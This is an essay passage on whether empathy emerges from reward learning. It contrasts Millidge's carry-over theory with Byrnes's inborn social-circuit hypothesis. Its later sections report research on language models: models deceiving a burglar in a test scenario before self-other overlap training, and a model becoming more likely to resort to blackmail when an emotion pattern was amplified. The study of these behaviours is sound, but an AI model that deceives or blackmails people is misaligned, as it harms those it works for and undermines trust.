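Suppose the learner now alternates between watching someone else eat chocolate, with no reward, and eating chocolate itself. If it corrects a fifth of the error each time, the first observation lowers w₁ from 0.5 to 0.4. Its own next piece of chocolate is then slightly better than predicted, which raises both weights by 0.02. The predicted reward for another's eating falls to about 0.17 after ten such rounds and about 0.07 after twenty. As the rounds continue, w₁ approaches 0 and the other weight approaches 1, and the response to another's eating disappears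 in the limit.

The objection holds only if another's eating really brings the learner nothing. The table shows where the weights settle under other conditions.

| What the learner experiences | w₁ | w₂ | Predicted reward when another eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own eating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Others eat and it gets nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Others eat and share, which is worth 0.3 to it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
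| Others eat and an inborn circuit gives it a reward of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Byrnes developed the point in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu with feta. The two look alike, but liking tofu doesn't make adults like feta, because their reward predictors have learned that the foods taste different. "I eat tofu" and "Ahmed eats tofu" differ at least as much, since only my own eating fills my stomach. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might at first enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but expects the feeling to vanish almost at once.

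He accepts that the concepts continue to overlap. Thinking about Ahmed's meal still uses what one knows about tofu, and thinking about Ahmed's happiness still uses some of what represents one's own. The overlap lets the animal represent another's feelings but gives it no reason to care about them.

A commenter on Millidge's post raised a different difficulty. A learner that picks up another's liking for chocolate may conclude that it would be good to be the one eating the chocolate. If there is only one piece, this leads to a fight over it.

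### Whether empathy does fade

Millidge answered that empathy often does fade. People get used to others' suffering when they see a lot of it, and he thinks many lose some empathy with age. Byrnes agreed that he might stop wincing if he saw people punched in the stomach every day, but he suspected this would be because wincing is unpleasant and he had learned to direct his attention elsewhere. He thought he would still wince if something made him look.

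These explanations make different predictions about pleasant feelings. If people merely avoid unpleasant empathy, they should seek out chances to share others' joy, and that empathy should not fade. If the reward predictor is correcting an error, shared joy should fade too. Millidge favours the second explanation, partly because people also seem to get used to strongly positive experiences they watch repeatedly.

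Carrillo's rats may not have had time to learn that another rat's shocks did not harm them. Recording from a rat as it watched hundreds of shocks in complete safety could test whether Byrnes's objection applies to real brains. It would apply if the cells stopped responding to the shocks but still responded to the laser. If the cells kept responding to the shocks, something would have to be preventing learning from correcting that response.

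Some infant evidence fits Byrnes's view. Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, and within months this gives way to concern without much distress. An early response that carries over from self to other may fade as a more lasting concern replaces it. The infants could also be getting better at calming themselves.

### Caring because it pays

The response can persist when others' welfare affects one's own, as in the third row of the table. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that this is true for the young of a very social species. They depend on others for food and protection, so a contented companion does predict good things for them, and they may learn to be kind without any inborn social motive.

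Byrnes doubted that such a habit of kindness would outlast the circumstances that rewarded it. He compared it to driving, which he had good reason to avoid as a child but started once he was old enough. By the same reasoning, a child who is kind to its parents only because it needs them can be expected to stop when it can support itself. He argued that some people are kind because it benefits them and may turn on you when it no longer does, while others find another person's happiness rewarding in itself.

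The commenter replied that kindness is still rewarded in most adult settings, so people have little reason to unlearn it. That may explain much everyday politeness, but not why anyone helps a stranger in secret, or why a monkey would go hungry to spare another a shock. The cooperative agents that Weis and colleagues trained would also have stopped cooperating if their partner could no longer respond.

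### Circuits that turn the signal into reward

Millidge's main answer was that when the reward predictor responds to another's state, another brain region could check whether that individual is a friend or an enemy, then issue a real reward or penalty. The animal would share a friend's happiness and enjoy an enemy's misfortune. This is the fourth row of the table in the chocolate example, where the learner expects a reward when a friend eats and now gets one, so it has no error to correct.

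This keeps the theory but gives up its most striking claim, because learning alone now gives the animal only a brief response to others, and evolution has to add a circuit that makes it last. Another commenter had predicted such an "evolved nudge". The commenter argued that a flinch at another's pain might survive because it does the animal little harm, but an animal that changes its plans to avoid the flinch gives something up, so learning should remove that habit unless something keeps rewarding it. Millidge partly agreed. He sees the carry-over as raw material from which evolution and later learning can make social emotions, both kind and unkind.

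Millidge had already allowed for such changes in the post, where he describes a brain-scanning study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. At first, both groups responded to suffering on either side. A moment later, the response to the other side weakened and the response to their own grew stronger. Millidge would expect an automatic response followed by adjustment, but the study cannot show whether the automatic part came from carry-over or from an inborn circuit.

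### Byrnes's inborn circuit

Byrnes asked how such a region would tell a friend from an enemy, and later called Millidge's account of the extra mechanism a bit vague. He proposed a more detailed account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into parts that learn, such as the cortex, and parts that contain inborn rules, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The inborn parts produce rewards, but they have difficulty using the cortex's information about other people, because all of it is learned and comes without labels that an inborn rule could respond to.

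His solution works roughly as follows.

1. Inborn detectors respond to the faces, voices and movements of one's own species, and switch on a signal that means one is thinking of another member of it.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is therefore one that it associates with the other person.
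3. A predictor that has learned to recognise pleasure and displeasure from one's own case reads out that feeling.
4. Because the signal is on, the inborn circuit treats the result as the other person's feeling. If the other is a friend, it issues a reward for pleasure and a penalty for displeasure. If the other is an enemy, it does the reverse.

The predictor in the third step would make the same kind of error as the chocolate learner if it kept updating. Byrnes proposes that the brain updates it only when a person is attending to their own feelings, and uses it without updating it when they are thinking of someone else.

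He illustrates this with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor learns that meetings with Zoe are stressful and makes the employee tense when she approaches. Another, trained only on the employee's own feelings, responds when Zoe seems stressed. The brain can thus track both how a situation feels to oneself and how it seems to feel to the other person.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why it matters where the carry-over occurs. Evolution can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that someone has only been told about. If the resemblance between the two affected only what the animal expects, the animal would soon learn that an unseen spider brings no penalty and would feel better as soon as it shut its eyes. If the resemblance also affects the circuit that issues penalties, thinking about the spider brings a real penalty, and the fear persists. He thinks sympathy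 for an absent friend works the same way.

The circuit does not always lead to help. Byrnes notes that a penalty for a friend's suffering gives one a reason to relieve it, but also a reason to look away, to see the friend as an enemy or to decide that nothing is wrong. Rats that kept away from a companion in a painfully tight cylinder may have been avoiding its distress. Byrnes also attributes some human kindness to another effect of the circuit. It often becomes active when the other person is looking at us, so we come to want that person to be pleased with us in particular.

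This account also links empathy to loyalty, which the other accounts mostly treat separately. Byrnes suggests that an animal comes to see another as a friend partly because good things, such as being fed, happen when the other is around. A reward learner would come to prefer certain companions much as a prairie vole does, and that preference would then determine whose distress the learner minds.

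This account is a hypothesis. Byrnes says he is less confident of the social circuit than of the parts he builds it from, and he can't say exactly which cells would carry it out. He still defended the general account in a revised version of the paper (2026). For rodents, he accepts that the explanation may be simpler: a happy squeak from one rat may directly trigger a reward in another. That would require only an inborn response to a sound, not the four steps above.

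He also writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that he had overstated the connection between protecting a predictor from correction and being kind. Protection only preserves a response. A phobia, for example, is a fear that experience never corrects. Whether a preserved response is kind depends on what the reward function rewards, which in this case is the belief that someone else is happy.

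### Where the self-model comes in

A self-model affects Millidge's carry-over by determining how far apart "me" and "you" are in the world model. We can show this with the chocolate learner by giving the feature "I eat it" a strength, s, instead of fixing it at 1. The clearer a creature's sense that it is the one eating, the larger s is. After training only on its own eating, the learner predicts a reward of 1 ÷ (1 + s²) when another eats. The predicted reward is 0.8 at s = 0.5, 0.5 at s = 1, and 0.2 at s = 2.

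A weak sense of self also slows the correction, because the learner has less information to tell the two situations apart. If s is zero, it can't tell them apart at all, so its prediction settles at the average reward, which is 0.5 if half of the eating it witnesses is its own.

On Millidge's theory, a creature that clearly distinguishes itself from others should have less automatic empathy, other things being equal. Gallup's thesis and Bischof-Köhler's studies of toddlers suggest that self-awareness goes with more empathy, but they concern perspective-taking and helping. A toddler with a clear sense of self might well catch fewer feelings from others while getting better at helping them.

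Byrnes's circuit requires a model of one's own feelings, since the predictor learns from them, and a way to distinguish self from other, which the inborn signal for "another of my kind" provides. It doesn't require any idea of oneself as an individual. That signal is the sort of label researchers still had to look for after the rat recordings. If it exists, an animal could both reuse its own pain circuits and keep track of whose pain it was.

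Millidge accepted that for artificial systems the result would depend heavily on how the system represents itself. A commenter worried that a program with no body, hunger or pain would share little with people that it could generalise from, and might develop separate circuits for itself and for humans. Millidge hoped that training on human writing would bring the two closer.

### Pushing self and other together

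Marc Carauleanu, whom Byrnes counts among those who make claims like Millidge's, has tried to train language models to represent themselves and others more similarly. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), he and his colleagues gave the models pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else. They measured the overlap by the mean squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts, and trained the model to reduce that difference.

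They then tested whether the models would deceive a burglar. Bob wants to steal the more expensive of two objects but does not know which room it is in. The model has to point him to a room and would prefer to lose the cheaper object. After training, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion.

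These effects are large, but they are not evidence of empathy. A model that points Bob to the expensive object may have become worse at distinguishing "which room would you send Bob to?" from "which room would you go to?" It would then give the honest answer without representing anything about how Bob feels. Honesty and concern can also conflict, since someone who cares about a person hiding from an attacker will lie to the attacker.

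A better test of empathy would make Bob's needs differ from the model's. Suppose the model has been told to collect peanuts and Bob is allergic to them. If greater overlap led the model to warn him, the model would be responding to his situation. If it sent him to the peanuts, it would only be treating him as a copy of itself, like the well-meaning agents that assume others share their tastes.

The experiment also leaves out the reward predictor that Millidge's argument depends on. It changes how similar the representations are, but doesn't test whether a value learned from the model's own case carries over to Bob's. And if Byrnes is right, later training on tasks that require the model to distinguish itself from others should make the representations less similar again.

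### Emotions learned from text

Language models have internal representations of emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how researchers found them in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded the patterns of internal activity that went with each one. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the model's behavior. For example, strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

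The patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, whether it belongs to the user, the model's own character or somebody in a story. The researchers found separate patterns for the current speaker's emotion and for the other party's. Both sets work the same way whether the user or the model is speaking, so they distinguish the speaker from the listener but do not permanently mark either one as the model.

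This resembles the shared concepts that Byrnes expects in any good world model. It also shows that a system can represent two parties' feelings separately without tying either to a lasting self. It does not show empathic concern, because a model needs the concept of despair to write any character who recognises it, including a villain.

The features probably have a different origin from the ones Millidge describes. In his account, an animal first learns what its own pain is like and then generalises to others. A language model first learns to predict text written by and about other people, which requires learning what frightens people, how they speak when frightened and what a kind friend says in reply. Later training gives it a character of its own to play, and it can apply what it has learned about other people to that character.

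Imitating text is therefore a third possible source of empathic behaviour, besides an inborn social motive and carry-over from one's own rewards. A model that has never felt grief could still comfort a grieving user, because comforting words usually follow messages about grief in its training text, or because people rewarded it for such replies in later training.
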